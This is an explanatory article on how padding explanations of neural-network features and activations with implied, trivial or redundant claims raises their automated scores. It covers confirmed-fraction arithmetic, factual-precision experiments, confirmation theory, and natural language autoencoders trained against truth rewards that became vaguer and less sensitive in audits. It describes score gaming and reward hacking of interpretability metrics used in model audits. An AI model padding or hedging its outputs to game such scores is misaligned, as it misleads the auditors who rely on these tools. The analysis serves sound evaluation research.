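# Padding neural-network explanations with implied or trivial claims to raise their scores

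## What is an explanation score, and what counts as padding?

In automated interpretability research, language models write plain-English descriptions of what goes on inside neural networks. A description might be that one unit of a network responds to the names of French cities, or that a model has already chosen a rhyme before it writes the second line of a couplet. These descriptions are often wrong, so researchers give them an explanation score, a number meant to show how well the text fits the network. Padding is material that can raise this score without telling the reader anything new about the network, whether or not anyone added it on purpose.

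An explanation here is any text or structured hypothesis about what a part of a network represents or does. A claim is one statement within it that could be true or false on its own. Explanations range from a single claim to several paragraphs containing dozens.

### What researchers try to explain

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer of the network, every token has its own long list of numbers, called an activation. The smallest thing one might explain is a neuron, a single unit that outputs one number per token. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) gives newcomers the leading account of why neurons are awkward to explain: a network represents more concepts than it has room to keep separate, so the concepts overlap and each neuron takes part in a great many of them.

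Researchers therefore often train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry is a feature, a direction or unit in the activations that researchers treat as one thing to explain. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) reports that usually fewer than 1% of the features are active on a given input. Researchers hope that each feature stands for a single concept, but training does not name the features, so someone has to look at the passages on which a feature is active and work out what they share. If the passages contain "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", the feature probably has to do with mathematics.

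A feature might fire (be active) on the names of French cities, such as Lyon, Nantes and Toulouse, and almost nowhere else. This behaviour is simple enough that a reader can tell immediately which statements about it are useful.

Explanations can also cover more than one feature. Some describe everything in a single activation, while others describe a circuit, a set of parts that work together to produce some behaviour. Šekrst and Geld recount that Lindsey and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin", and when the researchers replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". An experiment like this can refute an explanation, but it takes a lot of human work for every prompt.

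### Why the explanations need scores

Language models now produce too many explanations for people to check them all by hand. A sparse autoencoder typically has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, each with dozens of example passages and often several competing explanations. Kim and colleagues note that studies relying on human inspection have typically looked at around a hundred features. Language models write most of the explanations and also grade them. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI first automated the writing for neurons in 2023.

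A harder problem is that there is usually no correct answer to compare an explanation with. No list records what features or whole activations stand for, because they came from training and no person designed them. Researchers who do not know what an activation encodes cannot check a description of it directly, and Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives this as the reason for checking indirectly. A score replaces the question of whether an explanation is right and useful with one that a machine can answer many thousands of times.

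The answers matter outside research papers. Anthropic used sparse-autoencoder features, among other interpretability methods, in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, the part of pre-release testing that checks for behaviour such as sabotage.

### Four families of score

The most literal explanation score is the confirmed fraction, which is the number of claims a judge marks true divided by the number it rules on. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) compute a version called "claim accuracy" in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. A language model splits each description into single claims, checks those about the source text against that text, and sets aside predictions about what comes next and anything it cannot check.

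Simulator or classifier fit measures how well a model can predict a feature's activity from its explanation. A simulator is a model that reads the explanation and predicts how strongly the feature activates on each token, and the simulation score is the correlation between its predictions and the true activations. Detection and fuzzing require less compute. In detection, a model uses the explanation to decide whether a passage activates the feature, and in fuzzing, whether a set of marked tokens does.

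To compute a reconstruction score, a second model turns the explanation back into an activation, and the score measures how closely the result matches the original. This requires no list of claims or test passages. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) bases its method on reconstruction.

Tests for omissions check whether an explanation contains something the researchers already know. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with facts they could expect an activation to encode, such as a user's occupation when the context reveals it. For a circuit, a researcher can disable every part that the explanation leaves out and check whether the behaviour remains.

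None of the four scores directly measures what a reader has learned, and all of them depend on the details of the test. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) found that choices such as which passages to sample moved simulation, detection and fuzzing scores more than the design of the sparse autoencoder did. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) adds a baseline that every such score needs, an explanation-free rule that answers the scorer's questions without using the explanation. If a pipeline always crops its passages so that the most active token is in the middle, then "yes, if the middle token is marked" can be a very good rule for fuzzing, even though it involves no knowledge of what the feature does.

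### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built a natural language autoencoder (NLA) from two language models, both adapted from the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of text. It receives a fixed prompt in which the activation replaces one word's numerical code. The reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. It is a copy of the studied model, cut off at the layer the activation came from, with a small learned conversion at the end. It receives the verbalizer's text inside another fixed prompt and has no access to the original activation.

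Plain copies of the model make poor verbalizers because they have never been given an activation in place of a word, so they produce nonsense. The researchers therefore first trained the verbalizer and the reconstructor on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each activation. They then trained the two together. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer when the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from its text, while the reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to rebuild it more accurately. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to its initial style, because the reconstruction objective alone does not require the text to be readable or true.

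Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result on a scale where always guessing the average activation scores 0 and exact recovery scores 1. NLAs typically scored between 0.3 and 0.4 after training on the summaries, and the ones they evaluated scored between 0.6 and 0.8 after the full procedure. Anthropic has used NLA descriptions in pre-deployment audits of frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, and Bazzani and Mossing describe the practice as common.

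### Five kinds of padding

Suppose the explanation of the French-city feature opens with "It fires on the names of French cities", and a judge has tested this claim and found it true. If any of the sentences in the table came next, the reader would learn nothing new from it.

| Kind of padding | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entailed claim | A claim that must be true if another claim in the explanation is true | "It fires on some place names." |
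| Paraphrase | The same claim in other words | "It responds when the text names a city in France." |
| Near-tautology | A claim that its own wording makes true, whatever the feature does | "It fires on text related to its concept." |
| Generality | A claim that is true of almost any feature | "It is silent on most tokens." |
| Redundant detail | Specifics that leave the reader's picture of the feature unchanged | "It fires on Lyon, on Nantes, on Toulouse and on Lille." |

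Researchers already guard against some kinds of padding. In the grading instructions for one of their judges, Bazzani and Mossing warn against vague statements that are technically true, such as "this is a text about a topic". In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied biographies and other factual text, not explanations of networks. They identified two main tricks for raising the fraction of claims that are confirmed, which are stating trivial truths and repeating or paraphrasing whatever is most likely to be true.

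All five kinds of padding carry little information. The information in a claim, measured in bits, is minus the base-two logarithm of the probability that the claim is true, given what the reader already knows. A claim that was as likely to be false as true carries one bit, and a claim that was nearly certain beforehand carries almost none.

Whether a claim is padding depends on what the reader already knows. "It fires on some place names" is padding when it follows the claim about French cities. On its own it is vague, but it would still tell something to a reader who knew nothing about the feature. Vagueness is also a fault, and a vague explanation may still score well. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), one earlier scoring set-up depended so heavily on recall (the share of activating passages that an explanation catches) that broad explanations did well even when they were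 inaccurate. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives an example from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts explanations of features. The site's label for one feature was, in effect, web development instructions, but the feature had to do with the programming language Dart, and texts generated from the broad label did not activate it at all. That label is a bad explanation, but it is not padding because it was not added to a more specific claim.

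Redundant detail is the hardest of the five to identify. If the feature fired on Lyon and Nantes but not on Paris, a list of cities would correct the general claim and might be the most useful part of the explanation. Whether a detail is redundant also depends on the audience. A weak simulator that does not connect Lille with France may predict better with the list, even though a person who knows French geography learns nothing from it.

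Padding is also different from error. The claim "It fires on the names of German cities" is false and misleads a reader who believes it, whereas the padding in the table leaves a reader neither better nor worse informed. A confirmed fraction penalises a false claim if the judge catches it, but reconstruction may not. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tests NLA descriptions by changing one claim at a time and rebuilding the activation from the altered text. It counts a claim as grounded if the change makes the reconstruction measurably worse. For example, an NLA might describe the activation at the word "Lyon" as belonging to a French city. If swapping "French" for "Spanish" leaves the rebuilt activation just as close to the original, the claim was true but not grounded. A grounded claim can also be false, because the two halves of an NLA may come to share a wording that works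 as a signal between them but misdescribes the text.

Some repetition is useful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to a claim when it appears in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens, and they found that these claims were more likely to be true. Each description comes from a different activation, so each repeat is a further observation, even if neighbouring activations have much in common. A paraphrase within one description adds no observation. It can still help a reader, for instance by explaining "toponyms" as "place names", and it is harmless unless it is scored as a second success.

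### Where padding comes from

Padding may come partly from habit. Feature labels are short, typically 10 to 20 tokens according to *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which leaves little room for filler. An NLA writes hundreds of tokens for every activation. Its training starts with summaries written as short paragraphs under bold topic headings, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues observed that this style persists through the rest of training. The NLA may well write text for several headings even when the activation doesn't hold that much information. This is a plausible guess, since the researchers observed that the style persisted, not how much padding it contained.

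Training against a score is another source of padding, and there is some direct evidence for this. When Bazzani and Mossing penalised false claims throughout NLA training, their number fell, but apparently because the descriptions had become vaguer and more hedged. Dingeto rewarded a verbalizer for grounded text. The reward went up, but a separate audit of individual claims found no more grounding than before. The gain seems to have come from merging and repackaging sentences.

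Padding can also appear when a scorer splits a finished text into claims. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, a splitter takes the statement that the astronaut Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission in 1969 and may extract four claims: the full statement, the same statement without the year, the same statement without the mission, and that he was a pilot. The last three follow from the first. Rewriting claims so that each makes sense on its own can add to the problem. In *DnDScore* (2024), which also deals with factual text, claims rewritten this way were more redundant as a set because each now contained information from the others. A splitter could similarly turn the one claim in the French-city explanation into three: that the feature fires on names, on city names, and on the names of French cities.

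## Why does adding implied or obvious claims raise the fraction confirmed?

The confirmed fraction weights every claim equally, however bold or safe. A writer can therefore raise it by adding claims that are almost sure to be confirmed, without correcting any false ones.

### How the average moves

Suppose a judge has confirmed k of an explanation's n claims, so that the score is k/n. The writer then adds m claims, each of which the judge will confirm with probability q. On average mq of them pass, and the expected score becomes

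(k + mq) / (n + m).

Subtracting the old score from this gives the change:

(m / (n + m)) × (q − k/n).

The first factor is the new claims' share of the final list, which is always positive, so the score rises exactly when q is greater than k/n, that is, when an added claim is more likely to pass than the average existing claim. This holds even if the added claims don't pass or fail independently, because the expected number of passes is still mq.

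Suppose an explanation of the feature that fires on the names of French cities contains four claims. Two are true: the feature fires on the names of French cities, and it does not fire on the names of French rivers. Two are false: it fires more strongly on northern cities than on southern ones, and it fires only in passages about travel. The score is 2/4, or 0.50.

The writer now adds six claims: the feature fires on some place names, fires on some proper nouns, responds when the text names a city in France, does not fire on the name of the Loire, fires on text related to its concept, and does not fire on most tokens. All six are true, but they add nothing for a reader who has read the first four claims and knows roughly how features behave. The score is now 8/10, or 0.80, although both mistakes remain.

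When every added claim is true, only the two false claims fail, so the score is 1 − 2/(n + m). To reach 0.90, the list must have twenty claims, so the writer has to add sixteen. The table also gives the expected score when each added claim has only a 90% chance of passing.

| Claims added to the original four | Score if all additions pass | Expected score if each passes with probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
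| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 16 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 36 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| 196 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

The first few added claims account for most of the increase in the score. In the last column, the score approaches 0.90 but never reaches it, because added claims cannot raise an average above their own pass rate.

Padding helps weak explanations most. If a judge has confirmed 19 of 20 claims, adding six that are certain to pass raises the score only from 0.95 to 0.96, and adding claims that each have a 90% chance of passing would lower it on average. So padding narrows the gap between good and bad explanations, and it can reverse their order. The padded explanation above has two mistakes and scores 0.80, while an unpadded one that gets three of its four claims right scores only 0.75.

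The same rule discourages useful guesses. Suppose the writer thinks there is a 40% chance that the feature ignores Paris. Adding that claim to the original four lowers the expected score from 0.50 to 0.48. But if true, the claim would carry about 1.3 bits of information, far more than the six safe sentences combined.

An implied claim is true whenever the claim that entails it is true, so it is at least as probable. Adding one consequence for every claim in an explanation therefore never lowers the expected fraction of true claims. If the judge was right to confirm the stronger claim, q for its consequence is 1 unless the judge makes a new mistake. Obvious claims pass because they would be true of almost any feature, whatever the rest of the explanation says.

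Unlike the fraction confirmed, the probability that every claim in an explanation is true can never rise when the writer adds claims. Fitelson (2002), in *Putting the Irrelevance Back Into the Problem of Irrelevant Conjunction*, calls it a trivial fact that a conjunction is never more probable than one of its parts. Suppose an explanation makes four independent claims, each with a probability of 0.8. The expected fraction confirmed is 0.80, but the chance that all four are true is only 0.41. If the writer adds six more independent claims with a probability of 0.95 each, the expected fraction rises to 0.89, while the chance that everything is true falls to 0.30. If the six additions all follow from the original four, that chance stays at 0.41. However, if explanations were graded by this probability, the single sentence "It is silent on most tokens" would beat nearly any serious explanation.

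### How large the effect is in factual text

Jiang and colleagues measured how much implied or obvious claims can raise the fraction confirmed in biographies and other factual writing, where researchers call this fraction "factual precision". Their simplest example is a biography of Joe Biden that repeats ten times that he is a human, which gets a perfect score. They also trained two language models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and the older, smaller GPT-2, to write in two bad styles. One consisted of statements that are obviously true of any person. The other repeated easy facts and listed several alternatives wherever a fact was uncertain.

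FActScore, a widely used scorer, splits a text into claims and checks them against Wikipedia. Mistral's ordinary biographies scored 54.0%, while its uninformative ones scored 83.0% and its repetitive ones 78.0%. GPT-2 scored 82.2% with uninformative text, so a model with very little knowledge can outscore a much better model that writes ordinary biographies.

The size of the gain depended on the starting score, as the formula predicts. On cultural topics, Mistral's ordinary text already scored 81.5%, and the uninformative style raised this by only about seven points. On medical questions, which the researchers graded with a different scorer, the score rose from 83.4% to 83.6%. Repetitive text can also score poorly. GPT-2's repetitive biographies scored 35.4%, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model must have learned something about a person before it can repeat a true fact. Sentences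 like these have a q below 0.54, so adding them to one of Mistral's ordinary biographies should lower its score.

Another experiment is closer to padding in the sense used here, because it added sentences to an existing text. The researchers took biographies, extracted the claims the scorer had confirmed, and had a language model falsify each one with probability one half. They merged the results into readable summaries and appended sentences from the models trained to write badly. With enough of these sentences, the corrupted summaries scored higher than the clean ones.

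All of these texts came from models that the researchers had trained to exploit the score, so the results are evidence of what padding can do, but only weak evidence of how common it is in ordinary writing. The same arithmetic applies to descriptions of a network, but the pass rates of their general and specific claims have to be measured separately.

### Partial credit for a false claim

Adding the implications of a false claim can also raise the score. Suppose the explanation of the French-city feature contains the single claim "It fires on the names of German cities". The score is 0 out of 1. The writer then adds three claims that it implies: the feature fires on the names of some European cities, on some place names and on some proper nouns. All three are true because the feature fires on the names of French cities, so the score rises to 3 out of 4. A reader who trusts the explanation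 still believes that the feature is about Germany.

The writer doesn't have to do this on purpose. The splitter that turned one sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins into four successively weaker claims would do the same to a sentence with a mistake in it. If the text had said Apollo 12 instead of Apollo 11, the two claims that name the mission would be false. The other two, that Collins was a Command Module Pilot and that he was a pilot, would still be true, so the sentence would score 2/4 instead of the 0 it would get as a single claim.

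If a feature fires on the names of French cities, an explanation that says German cities is closer to the truth than one that says musical keys, and it seems fair for the score to reflect this. General claims capture the difference to some extent, since "It fires on the names of some European cities" follows from the first explanation but not the second. But the amount of credit depends on how many general claims the list contains. A writer can add many claims that fall between "German cities" and "proper nouns" in generality, and each one gets as much credit as a discovery.

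Listing alternatives is another way to get partial credit. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, a text containing the claims that a coin landed heads and that it landed tails scores 50%, even if the writer knows nothing about the coin, because one of the claims must be right. An explanation could similarly list French, German and Italian cities in three separate sentences as what the feature fires on, and it would score at least a third if one of these is right. Unlike implied claims, these alternatives mislead, because the reader cannot tell which to believe.

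### Splitting one claim into several

An explanation's score can change with how finely the scorer splits it into claims, even when the wording stays the same. For example, an explanation might correctly claim that a feature fires on the names of French cities and falsely claim that it fires only in passages about travel. It scores 1/2. If the scorer splits the true claim into three, each more specific than the last, it scores 3/4. Splitting a true claim into s parts always has the same effect as adding s − 1 claims that are sure to be confirmed, because everything a true claim implies is also true.

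Splitting a false claim can raise or lower the score. "It fires on the names of German cities and is silent on the names of rivers" is false as a whole, but its second half is true. As one claim it scores 0 out of 1, and split in two it scores 1 out of 2. Splitting raises the score whenever exactly one of the parts is false. If all the parts are false, the score falls, unless it was already zero. Fine splitting therefore favors explanations with one wrong detail per sentence over explanations that are wrong throughout.

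Jiang and colleagues ran FActScore on the same sets of biographies with two methods of splitting text into claims, FActScore's own splitter and one that produces smaller claims. Mistral's ordinary biographies scored almost the same with both, at 54.0% and 53.9%. The finer splitter lowered the score for Mistral's uninformative biographies from 83.0% to 75.9% and raised the score for GPT-2's repetitive ones from 35.4% to 40.5%. So changing the splitter may barely affect average scores for normal writing but move scores for padded writing by several points in either direction.

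### When confirming an implied claim teaches something

Implied claims can still be worth testing, because judges make mistakes and a single test seldom makes the stronger claim certain. If the stronger claim were already certain, the implied claim would be certain too, and testing it would be a waste of effort. Fitelson notes the general principle behind this. In the Bayesian account, evidence supports a hypothesis by raising its probability, so evidence that was already certain cannot support anything.

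Suppose the claim that the feature fires on the names of French cities starts with a probability of 0.50. A judge who is right four times in five confirms it, which raises the probability to 0.80. An error-free test then confirms a second claim that the first entails. How much more should the reader now believe the first claim?

The answer depends on b, the probability that the second claim would be true even if the first were false. If the first claim is true, the second is true for certain. If the first is false, which has a probability of 0.20, the second still holds with probability b. By Bayes' theorem the new probability of the first claim is

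0.80 / (0.80 + 0.20 × b).

If the second claim is "It fires on some proper nouns", many rival accounts of the feature would also make it true, such as that the feature responds to tourist destinations, football clubs or French surnames. If b is 0.9, the probability of the first claim rises only from 0.80 to about 0.82. The second claim could instead be "It fires on the word 'Limoges'", a French city that the judge has not yet tried and few tourists visit. If b is then 0.1, the probability rises from 0.80 to about 0.98.

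The French-city claim entails both of these second claims, so a reader can't use entailment alone to decide which test is worth running. A test is more useful when a pass would be surprising if the French-city claim were false. In that case, the test on proper nouns would reveal the error one time in ten, and the test on Limoges nine times in ten. Yet passing either test changes the confirmed fraction in the same way, from 1 out of 1 to 2 out of 2.

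Confirming a claim that follows from the French-city claim raises the base-2 logarithm of the French-city claim's probability by the number of bits the confirmed claim carried. Before the second test, the claim about proper nouns had a probability of 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.9, or 0.98, and so carried about 0.03 bits. The claim about Limoges had a probability of 0.82 and carried about 0.29 bits.

The rise to 0.98 assumes an error-free test, which is generous. If the judge passes 95% of true claims and 30% of false ones, a pass on the Limoges claim raises the probability of the French-city claim only to about 0.91. The increase could be smaller still when the same judge rules on both claims, because a judge who has accepted "It fires on the names of French cities" may accept everything that follows from it without looking at the network's activity again. In that case the second verdict adds no evidence,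 and the probability should stay at 0.80.

The order of the claims also affects how much information each one adds. Suppose one feature in four fires on names, one in eight of those fires on city names, and one in eight of the city-name features fires on French city names. An explanation that moves from the general to the specific gives the reader 2 bits, then 3, then 3 more. One that starts with French city names gives the same 8 bits in its first claim, and the other two claims add nothing.

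### Hempel on the consequences of a confirmed claim

A similar problem arises in the philosophy of science. In *Studies in the Logic of Confirmation (II.)*, Hempel (1945) looked for conditions that any definition of confirmation should meet. Under one of them, the "special consequence condition", an observation that confirms a hypothesis also confirms every consequence of that hypothesis. Hempel reasoned that a consequence asserts only all or part of what the hypothesis already asserts.

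Hempel's rule that evidence confirming a sentence also confirms whatever that sentence implies doesn't justify padding. He was asking whether an observation confirms a sentence, not counting how many sentences it confirms. His reason for the rule, that a consequence asserts only part of what the original sentence asserts, tells against counting the consequence separately. If "It fires on some place names" is only part of what "It fires on the names of French cities" asserts, then the judge already gave credit for that part when it confirmed the claim about French cities.

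Hempel also noticed that the condition fails if confirmation means successful prediction, because a hypothesis can make predictions that a weaker one does not. For instance, the French-city claim predicts that the feature will fire on "Lille", while "It fires on some place names" predicts nothing about Lille. If the feature fires on "Lille", only the French-city claim has made a successful prediction.

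The condition also fails when confirmation means an increase in probability. *The Confirmation of Scientific Hypotheses* takes a counterexample from Carnap (1950) and Salmon (1975), but a die shows the same thing. "It shows a six" entails "It does not show a five". Before anyone looks at the die, the first claim has a probability of 1/6 and the second 5/6. If someone then reports that the number is higher than four, the first probability rises to 1/2 and the second falls to 1/2, so the report supports the first claim but counts against the second.

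An implied claim is always at least as probable as the claim it follows from, but it may have been probable before any tests of the network. In that case, a judge who marks it true is reporting what the reader already knew, and the score counts that verdict along with the results of those tests.

### Popper on content and probability

The more a statement rules out, the more content it has and the less probable it is. Joining two statements produces one with at least as much content as either of them and at most as much probability. Karl Popper concluded from this that science cannot aim at both high content and high probability. He thought it should look for bold, informative statements and try hard to refute them.

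An implied claim has no more content than the claim it came from, and a tautology has none, because nothing could refute it. Adding such claims tends to raise the confirmed fraction because they are very likely to be true. Some later scoring designs weight claims by their information in an attempt to account for content, which Popper distinguished from probability.

Popper also argued early on, as Fitelson acknowledges, that a hypothesis's probability after a test should not be used to measure how well the test supports it. If a test lowers the probability of a general claim from 0.95 to 0.90 and raises that of a specific claim from 0.05 to 0.60, the general claim is still more probable, but the evidence favours the specific one.

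Content alone would also be a poor score, because a writer could raise it without limit by adding unrelated, nontrivial guesses. Popper's answer was that the content must survive severe tests. This raises the question of whether testing one claim can support another claim attached to it.

### Claims tacked on to a confirmed one

A tacked-on claim does not follow from the rest of the explanation and is unrelated to the evidence for it. Such claims create the problem of irrelevant conjunction, or the tacking problem, which arose with the idea that evidence confirms any hypothesis that entails it. Fitelson illustrates the problem with the return of Halley's comet in 1758, which confirmed Newton's theory of gravitation. Newton's theory together with Coulomb's law, which describes the force between electric charges, also entails the comet's return. On this view, the return confirms the pair, and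 would still do so however many unrelated laws one added.

Hempel rejected the principle that whatever confirms a hypothesis also confirms any stronger one, because combined with the consequence condition it would let any observation confirm any hypothesis. For example, observing that some object is a raven confirms the sentence "This is a raven". Under the principle, it also confirms the stronger sentence "This is a raven, and Hooke's law holds" (Hooke's law describes how springs stretch). That sentence implies Hooke's law, so by the consequence condition the observation confirms Hooke's law too. Hempel granted that evidence for Galileo's law of falling bodies is usually taken as evidence for Newton's more general theory, but he attributed this to the close link between the two, since Galileo's law is essentially a special case of Newton's.

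Bayesian philosophers have mostly rejected a different step in the argument. According to *Bayesian Confirmation Philosophy and the Tacking Paradox (iv)* (2013), they accept that evidence for a claim can also support that claim combined with an irrelevant one, but deny that it therefore supports the irrelevant claim. They add that the evidence supports the combination less than it supports the original claim.

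Whether this last point holds depends on how one measures support. *Re-solving Irrelevant Conjunction with Probabilistic Independence* (Hawthorne and Fitelson, 2004) compares three measures. The ratio measure divides the probability of the hypothesis after the evidence by its probability before. The difference measure subtracts the earlier probability from the later one. The likelihood ratio divides the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

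This example reuses the French-city claim, which starts at even odds and is checked by a judge who is right four times in five. The added claim is that another feature in the same layer fires on the names of chess openings. It has a probability of one half and is independent of the French-city claim and of the judge's verdict on that claim.

| Measure of support | Judge passes the French-city claim: alone | With the chess claim attached | Judge fails the French-city claim: alone | With the chess claim attached |
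|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Difference | +0.30 | +0.15 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Likelihood ratio | 4 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

When the judge passes the French-city claim, attaching the chess claim halves the support on two of the measures and leaves it unchanged on the ratio measure. Hawthorne and Fitelson prove that this pattern is general. They count the attached claim as irrelevant if, given the original claim, it does not change the probability of the evidence. Fitelson's earlier proof needed the stronger condition that the attached claim is independent of the hypothesis, the evidence and the two together.

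An implied claim also meets their condition for irrelevance, but their theorem excludes it because it must be true if the original claim is. Joining it to the original produces a statement that is true in exactly the same circumstances, so support for the explanation as a whole stays the same on all three measures, whereas a tacked-on claim usually lowers it. But adding an implied claim usually raises the fraction of claims confirmed.

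The last two columns of the table show that when the judge fails the French-city claim, adding the chess claim reduces the penalty on the same two measures that had penalised the addition before. The difference goes from −0.30 to −0.15, and the likelihood ratio moves from 0.25 towards 1, where evidence is neutral. Crupi and Tentori (2010), in *Irrelevant Conjunction*, extended the problem to hypotheses that the evidence counts against, and consider this version more troublesome. They suggest that the solution lies in the choice of measure. Maher (2004), in *Bayesianism and Irrelevant Conjunction*, objects more broadly that the earlier solutions do not hold for every measure and only reduce the conflict with the intuition that the evidence should not support the combination at all.

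The confirmed fraction is fairly well protected against tacked-on claims because the judge rules on each claim separately. The chess claim would have to pass its own test, and would lower the score if it were false. This protection disappears when the whole text gets a single score, such as a simulation or reconstruction score. An unrelated sentence can then share an accurate sentence's score, as long as it doesn't affect the prediction or the rebuilt activation.

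## Do truth-graded descriptions of activations drift towards safe, general claims?

Adding general claims to a description raises its confirmed fraction only if those claims pass more often than the rest. In NLA descriptions, they pass more than twice as often. NLAs trained only to reconstruct activations still don't drift towards safe claims, but an NLA did drift when researchers rewarded it for making correct claims.

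### General claims pass more often

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked what the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about passages similar to the model's pretraining text. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extracted the checkable claims from each description, sorted them by how specific they were, and judged whether the passage supported them. The researchers found Haiku generally reliable, though it sometimes miscategorised a claim.

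One passage concerned historical records of Korea's Joseon dynasty. Some claims named a theme (the text concerns Joseon records), some named an entity (it mentions a historical figure called Jungjong), and others gave details such as supposed quotations. Zhang and Turner (2026) report in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* that theme claims were true more often (64%) than claims about entities (28%) or details (24%). Most of the false claims were still related to the passage. For example, one description cited the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", the dynasty's official annals, which the passage did not mention.

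These rates cover only claims about the text the model was reading. People who audit models mostly want to know what the model was thinking, such as whether it suspected it was being tested, and claims about that can't be checked against any text. General claims about a model's thinking may or may not have the same advantage over specific ones.

### What the gap rewards

Suppose a description makes three claims about themes, four about entities and five about details, and each type passes at the rate given above. On average, 35% of its claims would be confirmed. Adding six more theme claims would raise this to 45%. Deleting the five detail claims instead would raise it to 43%, and keeping only the three theme claims would raise it to 64%.

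A truth score rewards both padding a description with safe claims and making it vague by leaving out risky ones. The padding wastes the reader's time, but the omitted claims may have been useful.

Specific claims can be useful even when most of them are false. Suppose a reader knows that a passage is about one of the Joseon dynasty's 27 kings and considers each equally likely. If the description names Jungjong, and claims of this kind are true 28% of the time, the probability that the passage is about Jungjong rises from about 4% to 28%. But a judge who can only answer "true" or "false" will mark such claims false 72% of the time.

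### Why claims that recur are more often true

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each passage and counted how often each claim from the final description appeared in the earlier ones. They found that repeated claims are more often true, and they advise readers to look for themes rather than rely on single claims.

A claim that recurs across tokens may be reliable, since an invented name is unlikely to come up at ten different tokens by chance. But a claim may also recur because it is general enough to fit every position. For example, "the text concerns Korean history" fits all ten tokens, while "the text has just broken off in the middle of a name" fits only one.

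Recurring claims could look more reliable only because more of them are general, and general claims are true more often. Suppose an NLA makes 100 theme claims, of which 64% are true, and 100 detail claims, of which 24% are true. Eighty of the theme claims and twenty of the detail claims recur, and within each group the recurring claims are true as often as the rest. Then 56% of the recurring claims are true, compared with 32% of the others.

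A fairer test would compare recurring details with details that appear only once, and do the same for themes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recorded how specific each claim was and whether it recurred, so their data would allow this test.

A repeated claim is more convincing when it could easily have been different. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, and the researchers studied five such transcripts, each with a different answer language. The NLA descriptions repeatedly mentioned that language long before the answer began, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers later found faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated answers. "The user's first language is Russian" does not fit every conversation, so it cannot have recurred just because it was general.

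### Reconstruction training pushes the other way

Because judging a description does not change it, the advantage of general claims matters when someone trains an NLA on the judge's verdicts or uses those verdicts to choose between NLAs. Ordinary NLA training rewards only reconstruction, and its descriptions seem to become more specific without becoming more accurate.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained NLAs on three open models and had a language model check the NLAs' claims against the source text. Late in training, the text contradicted or did not support 78% to 84% of the claims. For four NLAs that Anthropic had released, the range was 76% to 93%. False and unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved, but the descriptions also became better at distinguishing a text from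 a very similar one.

Zhang and Turner trained an NLA on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, and the share of its claims that a judge found plausible fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat for their Claude NLAs. A drift towards safe claims should have made the descriptions more accurate, but none of the three groups saw accuracy improve.

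A sentence that fits every text does not help rebuild any particular activation, and it uses up some of the limited length. Zhang and Turner tested an extreme case by adding "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary on which they first trained an NLA. The NLA learned to end each description with this sentence, but dropped it completely within the first 100 of about 780 rounds of reinforcement learning. However, most general claims carry some information. For example, "The text concerns Korean history" helps with reconstruction because it is false of most texts.

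### What happened when researchers rewarded true claims

Bazzani and Mossing ran the most direct test so far. They took three NLAs that had already trained on reconstruction for 500 rounds and continued for 50 more with an extra reward for accuracy. Claude Opus 4.8 acted as the judge. It saw the text up to the token in question, four short continuations sampled from a model, and eight descriptions of the same activation, and gave each description a score s from 1 to 9. The researchers then added

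0.0213 × (s − 5) / 4

to the reconstruction reward. The extra term ranges from −0.0213 to +0.0213, and they chose its size so that it would account for about half the variation in the total reward. Training favours whichever of the eight descriptions scores best, so leaving out one wrong name may be enough to win.

This made the descriptions substantially more accurate, and most of the researchers' other tests showed no meaningful decline. However, sensitivity to steering did decline. To test it, the researchers add a direction that represents some concept to the model's activations while it reads unrelated text, and check whether the NLA mentions the concept. One likely reason for the decline is that the judge compares claims with the text and its continuations. The added concept is in the activation but not in the text, so an NLA that has learned to stay close to the text will tend to leave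 it out, even though auditors would want to know about this kind of content.

Bazzani and Mossing first penalised false claims throughout training, which led to vague, hedged descriptions. One of their two examples uses a text announcing an event run by a Korean language programme, with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago, while the NLA trained to avoid false claims wrote "likely university setting".

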